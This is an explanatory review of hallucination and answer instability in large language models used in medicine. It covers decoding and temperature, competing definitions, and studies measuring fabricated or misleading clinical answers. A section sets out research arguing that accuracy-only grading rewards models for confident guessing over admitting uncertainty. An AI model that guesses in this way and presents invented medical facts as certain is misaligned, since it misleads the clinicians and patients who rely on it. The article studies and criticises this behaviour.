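# Hallucination and instability of large language models in medicine and biomedicine

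## What hallucination, instability and prompting mean in medical settings

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Doctors, patients and researchers use these models to answer medical questions, draft and summarise clinical notes, and extract data from published papers. Most of the output reads well, but some of it is false, invented or unsupported by the patient record that the user supplied. This is usually called hallucination. Models also sometimes answer the same question differently when nothing relevant has changed, which is called instability.

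Well before chatbots arrived, biomedical researchers sorted and labelled text with much smaller programs that they trained on hand-labelled examples. On many of those tasks, the smaller programs have done better than a chatbot given written instructions.

### How a model produces text

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model first scores every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding step then picks one token and adds it to the text before the cycle repeats (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Decoding often involves a random draw, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a small early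 difference can change the rest of the text. For example, a draft assessment that opens with "pneumonia" will continue differently from one that opens with "pulmonary embolism".

Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw strays from the top-scoring token. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A German-language medical primer, *Technical foundations of large language models*, uses the unfinished sentence "The heart beats in the …". Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "chest" 70%, "body" 20% and "night" 10%. Halving the temperature lifts "chest" to 91% and leaves "night" with 2%. Doubling it pulls "chest" down to 52% and raises "night" to 20%. In a list of possible diagnoses, according to *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability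 in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, a low temperature may favour the most probable conditions and pass over rarer ones, while a high temperature brings more variety and more risk of implausible suggestions.

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token each time. This should make the output fully predictable, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to the servers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which varies with traffic, can change that order. The scores then shift slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

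A small change in temperature may have little effect on short clinical answers. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, researchers ran 192 patient descriptions through eight model configurations at temperatures of 0 and 0.1. The diagnoses at the two temperatures matched in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs. Two runs have many more chances to differ when they produce a full-page note.

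### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and omissions

No step in this cycle checks a statement against medical knowledge or the patient's record. A workable definition of hallucination is therefore output that reads plausibly but is false, invented, or unsupported by the source the model received. This covers two kinds of mistake, which a clinician would look for in different places.

A factual error contradicts medical knowledge. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Yubin Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a model recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant. Amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice in pregnancy, and a doctor can spot the mistake without seeing her file.

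A faithfulness error contradicts the supplied document or adds to it. In another of the paper's examples, an emergency note recorded that a patient denied edema (swelling from trapped fluid), but the model's summary reported that she denied leg swelling. The paper counts this as a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body and the note did not mention her legs. A busy clinician might well accept the summary, and human graders have to decide many cases as subtle as this one.

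An omission is clinically relevant content that the output should have included but did not. If a summary leaves out a severe penicillin allergy noted in the record, the next doctor may prescribe amoxicillin. Counting false statements would not detect this omission, because every sentence in the summary can still be true.

### One word, many definitions

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases up to October 2023, collected 333 records that gave a definition, and found no consistent one. They also report objections to the term because software has no senses to deceive and because, psychiatric researchers have argued, the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

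"Confabulation", a popular replacement for "hallucination", is also used inconsistently. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* applies it to data with no basis in the source document. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* cites a definition under which a confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, changing from run to run for irrelevant reasons. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however one rephrases the question.

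Definitions of hallucination can differ just as widely in medicine. Yubin Kim's group counts an output as a medical hallucination if it gets a fact wrong, contradicts itself or lacks backing from authoritative clinical sources, provided that the flaw could change a clinician's decision. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for output that fails to address the prompt. When they asked LLaMA 2, a model now several generations old, to name the topics of an article, it sometimes returned a request for the list of topics. Chen and colleagues count that reply as a hallucination, but it would hardly qualify under Kim's definition because it makes no clinical claim. A fluent argument for the wrong drug is clearly a medical hallucination under Kim's definition, whereas Chen and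 colleagues would score choosing that drug on an exam as an ordinary mistake.

Looser definitions of hallucination produce higher counts. *Psychological First Aid by AI* put 49 questions about helping people after disasters to two older chatbots and reported hallucinations in 9 of ChatGPT-4's answers and 24 of Gemini's. The count included invented names and wrongly assumed locations, but also unrequested guidelines and scripted role-play, which are irritating but not false.

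Some studies mark the answer "I don't know" as wrong and count it as a hallucination. Hazel Kim's group audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered the group's survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

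*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) is the most recent review of the topic in medicine. It is a scoping review, which maps a literature without necessarily estimating an effect. Heydari and Alavi searched four databases for English-language work from January 2018 to July 2026 and kept 21 of 2,051 records. Only five of the 21 tested anything; the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Heydari and Alavi did not pool the results because the sources differed in design, model, setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination. Researchers have done more testing than the five studies suggest. For example, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) falls within the search window but is not among the five,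 so the review is better evidence of disagreement over terms than of how much testing exists.

A "hallucination rate" in medicine depends on what counts as a hallucination, the unit of counting and the reference used to check the output, so two rates are comparable only when all three match. If one sentence in a 40-sentence note is invented, the rate is 2.5% when counted by sentence and 100% when counted by note. A summary that copies a wrong dose from the record would pass a check against that record but fail one against a drug manual. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation state which reference it assumes.

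### Repeatability and robustness

Repeatability is how closely a model's answers agree when it is given the same input again under the same conditions. Robustness is how closely they agree when the input changes in a way that should not affect the answer, such as a paraphrase, reordered answer options or a different patient surname. Some papers call robustness "reproducibility", so readers have to check which test the researchers ran.

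A model's measured stability also depends on how agreement is calculated. Suppose a model reads one case ten times and answers "pulmonary embolism" nine times and "pneumonia" once. Ninety per cent of the answers match the most common one, but if every answer is compared with every other, only 36 of the 45 pairs match, which is 80%. Neither figure shows whether the patient has an embolism, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

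*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that answers to multiple-choice questions are trivial to compare because each is a single letter. Free-text answers are harder to compare because two discharge summaries may agree on every clinical point but share hardly a sentence. When Hazel Kim's group varied the decoding settings, Llama models produced identical wording only 34% of the time, but the labels the researchers derived from the answers agreed 85% of the time.

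Average scores can hide instability. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare, cites evidence that changing the temperature does not significantly affect how consistently models perform across clinical tasks. Even so, two runs can each get 80% of cases right but fail on different patients.

Some errors are failures of both accuracy and robustness. A model may answer a question wrongly, then correctly when someone rephrases it without adding any information. Hazel Kim and colleagues call this a semantic illusion, in which the model can access the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. They found that mitigation works much better on these errors than on errors that persist through every rephrasing.

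### Prompting, fine-tuning and classifiers

A prompt is the text that a user submits. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, such as "Does this report describe an adverse drug event? Answer yes or no." A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by training the model further on labelled examples of the task, often hundreds or thousands. The answer that human annotators assigned to each example is called the gold label. Researchers use gold labels both to fine-tune models and to score them.

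A supervised classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign labels from a fixed list. In biomedicine it is often a fine-tuned version of BERT, a family of comparatively small language models that encode text for labelling and do not generate answers. Some versions are first trained on specialist text. According to *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, BioBERT and PubMedBERT were trained on PubMed articles and ClinicalBERT on clinical notes.

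A BERT classifier converts a passage into numbers and uses them to score each permitted label. It can choose the wrong label, but it cannot produce one outside the permitted set, and it does not draw tokens at random. A generative model such as GPT writes its label as text, so it can also return something that is not a permitted label. When Chen and colleagues asked a GPT model for one of six fixed labels describing how a chemical relates to a protein, it sometimes wrote "SUBSTRATE" where the expected code was "CPR:9". A person can guess what that means, but a program looking for an exact match will mark it wrong. The paper calls such answers "inconsistent", meaning that their format varies, not that the model gave a different answer on a second run.

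Much of the comparison between the two kinds of model rests on three tasks:

- Named entity recognition finds the names of things such as diseases, drugs and genes in a passage, which is harder than it sounds when "AP2" can be a gene, a chemical or a cell line.
- Relation extraction identifies how two named things are connected in the text, for instance whether a drug inhibits a protein.
- Document classification assigns a whole text to one or more categories, such as "treatment" or "prevention" for an article on COVID-19.

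### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, 90 describe no adverse drug event and 10 describe one. A model labels 88 of the 90 correctly but finds only 3 of the 10.

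| Class | True cases | Correctly labelled | Wrongly given this label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse event | 90 | 88 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Adverse event | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Micro-F1 is computed from all the decisions pooled together. With 91 right and 9 wrong, it is 0.91, which looks excellent. Macro-F1 averages the two class scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one, and it is 0.68. A program that labelled every report "no adverse event" would miss every adverse event and still reach a micro-F1 of 0.90, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

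A similar but smaller gap appears in real results. On a set of COVID-19 articles, Chen and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.67 and a macro-F1 of 0.60 for the same zero-shot GPT-3.5 model.

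## Three views of how serious the problem is

Researchers agree that language models sometimes make things up, but disagree about how serious this is for medicine. Some attribute fabrication to the way models are trained and graded, and conclude that it can be reduced but not eliminated. Others expect errors to keep declining as models reason better and work from trusted documents, and argue that outdated benchmarks (standard test sets) exaggerate the remaining problem. A third group recommends choosing the tool by task, using supervised classifiers to assign fixed labels and prompted models for open-ended reasoning.

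Some authors hold more than one of these views. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report large gains in reasoning and blame some apparent errors on old benchmarks. But they also recommend supervised models for extraction and call hallucination a key obstacle to clinical use.

### Fabrication as a product of training and grading

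Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the most developed argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. In April 2026, they published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Half of the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the other half concerns the tests that developers later use to compare models.

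The argument starts from an assumption that favours the model, which is that its training text contains no false statements. Take all the plausible statements the model could write, and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell which items are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

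error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it classifies wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

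The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of error separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the statement's weight in the test is only half of 1/|E|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability. In a calibrated model, the statements below the threshold must still have the same total probability as they do in real text. There are few valid statements to receive that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

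Suppose, for example, that one person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, and that the model always names a date, choosing each of the 365 with equal probability. That probability, 1/365, is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, for a misclassification rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

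### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact it cannot know. Theh share of observations that have appeared only once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. For example, if a fifth of the patients at a clinic this year had a diagnosis that the clinic saw only once, the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis new to the clinic is also about a fifth.

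Applying this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, gives a second lower bound. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise theorem subtracts corrections for δ, for the number of possible wrong answers and for the number of training examples, N. The last correction, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. The theorem gives no useful bound for national capitals, which appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong.

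Much medical knowledge is harder for a model to learn than country capitals but easier than people's birthdays. A drug's side effects often resemble those of related drugs, so a model can learn them as a pattern. The exact number of patients who dropped out of a small trial is closer to a birthday, because a model can't infer it from similar facts.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references do not fit this explanation well. Authors, journals and databases all repeat the details of a publication, so few references should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the model is poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The same cause explains why DeepSeek-V3, which reads text in multi-letter tokens, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds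 are in "DEEPSEEK".

### When guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under the grading instructions of the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

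A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a model has to give the dose of a rarely used drug. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of probability.

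| Points lost if wrong | Answering pays when p is above | Score at p = 10% | Score at p = 60% | Score at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model should give a dose even when it is 90% likely to be wrong, but if a wrong answer loses three points, the model should not give an answer that is only 60% likely to be right. Real stakes vary too much for one penalty to suit every question, so Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include its own scoring rule.

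Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher depends on how wrong answers are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per 100 questions compared with −56 for o4-mini.

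In February 2026 the group also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than always replying "I don't know".

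### Abstaining and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although the pretraining result is sometimes taken as proof that it is. They describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates. The bound doesn't rule it out because the program is badly calibrated, replying "I don't know" far more often than such replies appear in its training text. The bound therefore limits models that imitate their training text closely, and developers can train a model to imitate it less closely. OpenAI's company post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), also concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

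Abstaining has a price, however. An assistant that declined every difficult clinical question would fabricate nothing and help hardly anyone.

The argument is also weaker for models that can look things up. The theorem about rare facts applies to an algorithm that has only its training examples, and leaves out the information a model gets by checking a drug database before answering. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but they argue that accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters. Rare facts also explain little about hallucination in clinical summaries, where the model already has the patient's record.

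The papers do not estimate how often any model fabricates medical content, and SimpleQA is not a medical test. In the theory, a wrong birthday and a fatal dose each count as one error, and omissions do not count at all. The analysis of scoring shows an incentive to guess, but not how much of today's fabrication results from it.

### Reviews that call hallucination structural

Some medical reviews go further than Kalai and colleagues. *Rethinking Medical LLM Hallucinations*, a survey of definitions, benchmarks, detection and mitigation, calls hallucination "a structural property of probabilistic language generation rather than a fully removable bug". It argues that a better model or search tool rarely makes the whole clinical system reliable, so hospitals should manage hallucination as a risk of the system and plan to catch errors before they reach a patient.

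*Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments* (Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls zero hallucinations an "unattainable ideal". Huang recommends sending high-risk questions, such as children's doses, to a clinician however confident the model appears. That is sensible advice, but the review is weak evidence that hallucination is structural. It covers only 11 studies, and some of its citations do not match its claims. For example, Huang claims that hallucination rates reach 15–40% on medical questions, but cites a 2021 paper that introduced a set of exam questions and was published before ChatGPT existed.

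Theoretical computer science offers better support. The 2025 Kalai paper cites proofs that, for broad classes of formal languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also constructs cases in which no algorithm can get below a chosen error rate. But these proofs concern abstract languages, and a clinical product can decline to answer some questions, giving up some valid output to avoid invalid output.

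Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of training and evaluation, not an inherent deficiency. Their theory supports the claim that models will keep fabricating while developers reward guessing, but not the stronger claim that no useful medical system could avoid fabrication.

### Better reasoning, better grounding and outdated tests

Those who expect errors to keep shrinking can point to two mechanisms, reasoning and grounding. In reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model related to DeepSeek-V3, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Grounding gives the model trusted documents to work from, often through a search. Yubin Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting and search reduced medical hallucinations, though a non-trivial share remained.

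Progress between model generations also supports this view. Hou and colleagues compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with GPT-4o on nine sets of biomedical questions. When the prompt included five worked examples, average accuracy was 65.7% for GPT-4o and 76.8% for GPT-5. The gains were largest on difficult reasoning, at 29 percentage points on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, and 22 points on DiagnosisArena, which uses published case reports. On MedQA, drawn from US licensing exams, GPT-5 reached 95.6%.

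When a model does that well, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. Four medical experts reviewed a sample of questions whose answers had been marked wrong, without knowing which model had written which answer. They found outdated clinical standards, questions with several defensible answers, answer formats too crude for the evidence, and annotation errors. In one case, the answer key had "PFAPA syndrome", a disorder of recurring fevers, and GPT-5 gave the more specific "adult PFAPA syndrome". In another set, some studies had conditional findings that did not fit the permitted answers of "yes", "no" and "maybe".

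Hou and colleagues conclude that a "substantial fraction" of the apparent errors came from the benchmarks, but they give no figure and describe their sample as modest. They sampled only answers marked wrong, but an outdated answer key can also mark outdated advice as correct, and their review would miss those cases. The audit therefore shows that some apparent errors are not real, but it does not show that benchmarks overstate the total number of errors.

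The experts classed 62.4% of GPT-5's errors as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination or misreading the question. This fits the idea that better reasoning will remove much of the remaining error. However, a definition of hallucination that covers every plausible false statement would include many of these errors. All nine question sets also score models on accuracy, which measures fabrication indirectly and creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

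### Fitting the tool to the task

The third view concerns where to use language models more than how good they are. Suppose a hospital wants to sort 100,000 reports into "adverse drug event" and "no adverse drug event". A supervised classifier can only output one of these two labels, so using a classifier lets the hospital avoid part of the problem even if it remains unsolved in language models.

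Hou and colleagues recommend fine-tuned BERT models for classification when labels are stable and volume is high, and specialised extractors for finding names and relations. They would use GPT-5 to answer questions and to settle ambiguous cases or suspected annotation errors. This advice fits an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4 came close to the best systems at answering questions but trailed well behind fine-tuned models at extraction.

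Supervised models have drawbacks too. Someone has to label the training examples, and a classifier trained on one hospital's reports may do badly on another's. In the first weeks of an epidemic there may be no labelled examples, whereas a prompted model can start from a written instruction. Classifiers also cannot draft a discharge summary or explain a diagnosis to a patient, so the advice to choose another tool does not solve the problem of fabrication in such work.

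### The questions that divide them

The most basic disagreement is over how common fabrication is in the models and tasks that clinicians now use. Kalai and colleagues and the optimists both expect the rate to fall, so a fall alone would not settle it. Settling it requires knowing whether the rate keeps falling when a model has good documents and is allowed to abstain, and whether the remaining errors could hurt someone.

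How serious the problem is also depends on whether tests can detect fabricated content. If an automatic check caught nearly all of it, a hospital could tolerate a model that sometimes made things up. Comparing two answers, as in the *Nature* experiment, catches some errors but misses a wrong answer that the model repeats.

The seriousness of instability also depends on its consequences. Running the model a second time may change only the wording of its answer and leave the treatment the same, but if it changes the diagnosis or the dose, the patient's care depends partly on chance.

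Finally, it is unclear why prompted models trail supervised ones on fixed-label tasks. They may lack the ability, or the prompt may omit information that the training examples contain. Suppose annotators have agreed to mark the full phrase "type 2 diabetes" as the disease name, not just "diabetes". A classifier learns this convention from thousands of examples, while a model told only to "find the diseases" has to guess it. If missing information explains most of the gap, fuller instructions should close it, and the case for separate tools would then rest mainly on cost and consistency.

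## How often answers to medical questions contain false or invented content

Published rates of false or invented content in answers to medical questions range from zero to more than 80%. The highest rates come from tests that include a false detail in the question or ask something unanswerable, and many of the figures still cited are for models from 2023 and 2024. Recent general-purpose models do much better on ordinary questions, but studies of those questions tend to grade the overall quality of an answer rather than count what the model made up.

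### Questions designed to mislead

In one of the broader tests, Yubin Kim and colleagues gave seven tasks to 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised in medicine. The November 2025 version of their paper reports that the median general-purpose model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model.

These tasks come from Med-HALT, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucination, and patients and doctors rarely ask questions like them. In three of the tasks, the model must judge a randomly chosen answer that the prompt presents as correct, notice that a multiple-choice question has no right option, or recognise that a medical question is nonsense. The other four test recall of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The model must give an article's title from its ID number or link, or the link from the title or abstract.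 Like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory, ID numbers follow no pattern, so a model without a search tool is unlikely to recall most of them. The 76.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often everyday medical answers are sound.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave one point for a correct answer and deducted a quarter of a point for an incorrect one, with no separate score for abstaining. A model that replied "I don't know" would therefore lose as much as one that invented an answer.

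Kim and colleagues also tested step-by-step prompting, often called chain-of-thought prompting. In the first version of their paper, they added "Let's think step by step" to each question. In the later version, step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which removed about three-quarters of its errors. Many newer models reason this way without being told to, so the instruction may help less now.

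In a more realistic test published in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. They counted how often six models elaborated on the invented detail. For instance, a model would fail if it explained what a raised level of an imaginary antibody meant for the patient.

On average, the six models repeated or expanded on false medical information from users 66% of the time. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports a highest rate of 83%. Adding a prompt that warned the models about inaccurate information reduced the average to 44%, and reduced the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, as one would expect if the top-scoring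 continuation is itself false.

These models are now old, but the test imitates a fairly common mistake, since patients misremember drug names and doctors mistype. Because every description contained a false detail, the study can't show how often the warning would make a model doubt a real but rare finding. A hospital would want to know that before adding such a warning to every prompt.

### Ordinary questions

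The best general models now make few mistakes on standard exam questions. A study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI tools for clinicians. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, which grades open-ended health conversations against physicians' criteria. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while both clinical tools scored a little over 60%.

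None of these scores is a hallucination rate, because a HealthBench answer can lose points for leaving something out and an exam candidate can pick the wrong option without inventing anything. Physicians also graded answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice. According to heise online's *Medicine*, they found no statistically significant difference in safety between the systems, although their comments mentioned safety-relevant omissions especially often for OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the design and claims of the study's first submission but allowed that the basic observation might be right.

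In a test of chatbots that the public uses, a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic", Houston (2026) reports in the *Irish Times* column *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* This doesn't necessarily conflict with a 97% exam score. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of options, one of which is right, whereas a member of the public may leave out an important symptom or start from a false belief. The "highly problematic" rating also applies to the whole answer, so the figure doesn't show how many of those answers contained anything invented.

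Many people also use customised chatbots, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and tools. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 that offered medical advice in January 2026 and tested 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and the 250 with the fewest. They gave each chatbot a clinical scenario from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and asked the same question five times. A language model graded the answers for factual accuracy, and between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8 out of 1.

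That range is the share of products that scored below a cut-off on one scenario, not a hallucination rate. A chatbot scoring 0.79 is included in that share, while one scoring 0.81 is not. The average score was 0.92. The audit's more useful finding may be that users have little information to help them choose a chatbot. Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with factual accuracy (−0.03), and about nine in ten of all the medical chatbots in the store had no ratings.

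### Questions about a patient's record

Models can also become less accurate when they answer from a longer medical record. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested BioMistral-7B, a small medical model from early 2024, on 962 questions about real patients' hospital discharge summaries. The model answered 63.8% of the questions correctly overall. Its accuracy was 74.1% with one summary to read, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three.

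GPT-4o classified the errors in the 348 wrong answers and found factual errors in 98.0%, incomplete reasoning in 82.2% and fabricated sources in 5.2%. An answer could have more than one type of error. The model that wrote the answers mostly mixed up information in the record. For example, it might give the procedure from a patient's first admission when the question was about the second.

Liao and colleagues treat all 348 answers as hallucinations, which uses the term too broadly. Their examples of errors include a list of discharge medicines that dangerously omits warfarin, a blood thinner, and a vague but true reply that a patient's potassium was "low" when the record gave it as 3.1.

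### Does reasoning matter more than knowledge?

Kim and colleagues take the medical models' poor results as evidence that reasoning ability and broad pretraining protect against hallucination better than specialised medical training. They also report that physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. If this is right, a hospital would do better with the best general model than with one marketed for medicine.

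The comparison between the two groups can't support that conclusion, because the models differed in much more than their training material. The first version of the paper compared o1, Gemini 2.0 and other large general models from 2024 and early 2025 with PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare. Ogundoyin and colleagues list PMC-LLaMA at 7 billion parameters (learned weights) and MedAlpaca at 13 billion, and date both to April 2023. Two years is a long time in this field, so a small general model from 2023 would probably have done badly too.

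Kim and colleagues' later version includes a newer medical model, Google's MedGemma, and reports scores of only 28.6–61.9% for medical models of this kind, so age can't fully explain the low scores. Size still might, since MedGemma has at most 27 billion parameters and is built to run on modest hardware, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is Google's flagship model from the same year.

A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it started from, which holds size and age constant. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the medical version did better than its Gemma 3 base models on medical tasks. Those tasks measured accuracy, not hallucination, and Google was testing its own product. Still, the result suggests that medical training helps and that Kim and colleagues' medical models lost for other reasons. The *Nature Medicine* study has the same confound, which the researchers seem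 to recognise. According to heise online, they suspect that the general models won because of more extensive training data and faster development cycles.

The physicians' audit has a different weakness. In the first version of the paper, the physicians reviewed answers about 20 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The prompts supplied the case and asked the model to put events in order, interpret the laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. Supplying the facts made the audit less likely to expose gaps in the model's knowledge, and asking for timelines made it more likely to find errors about time.

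The seven physicians who annotated the hallucinations also disagreed about their type and clinical risk. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.272 for type and 0.347 for risk. Three of them reviewed the same GPT-4o timeline, and each objected to something different. One noticed that it left out the patient's gastric bypass, which mattered for the diagnosis. Another thought it mishandled two earlier visits to the doctor, and the third said it put findings at the wrong times. This much disagreement makes a figure such as 64–72% less certain than it appears.

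Errors also probably do not divide neatly into failures of reasoning and failures of knowledge. In the Med-HEAL data, most wrong answers had both a factual error and incomplete reasoning. If nearly all of a strong model's remaining errors are failures of reasoning, that may only be because it has already learned the facts.

The chain-of-thought prompting result is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. Writing out the steps reduces hallucination on these tasks. But it may also help a model recall more facts, so the result doesn't show that knowledge matters less than reasoning.

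### What clinicians report

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% said they had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients.

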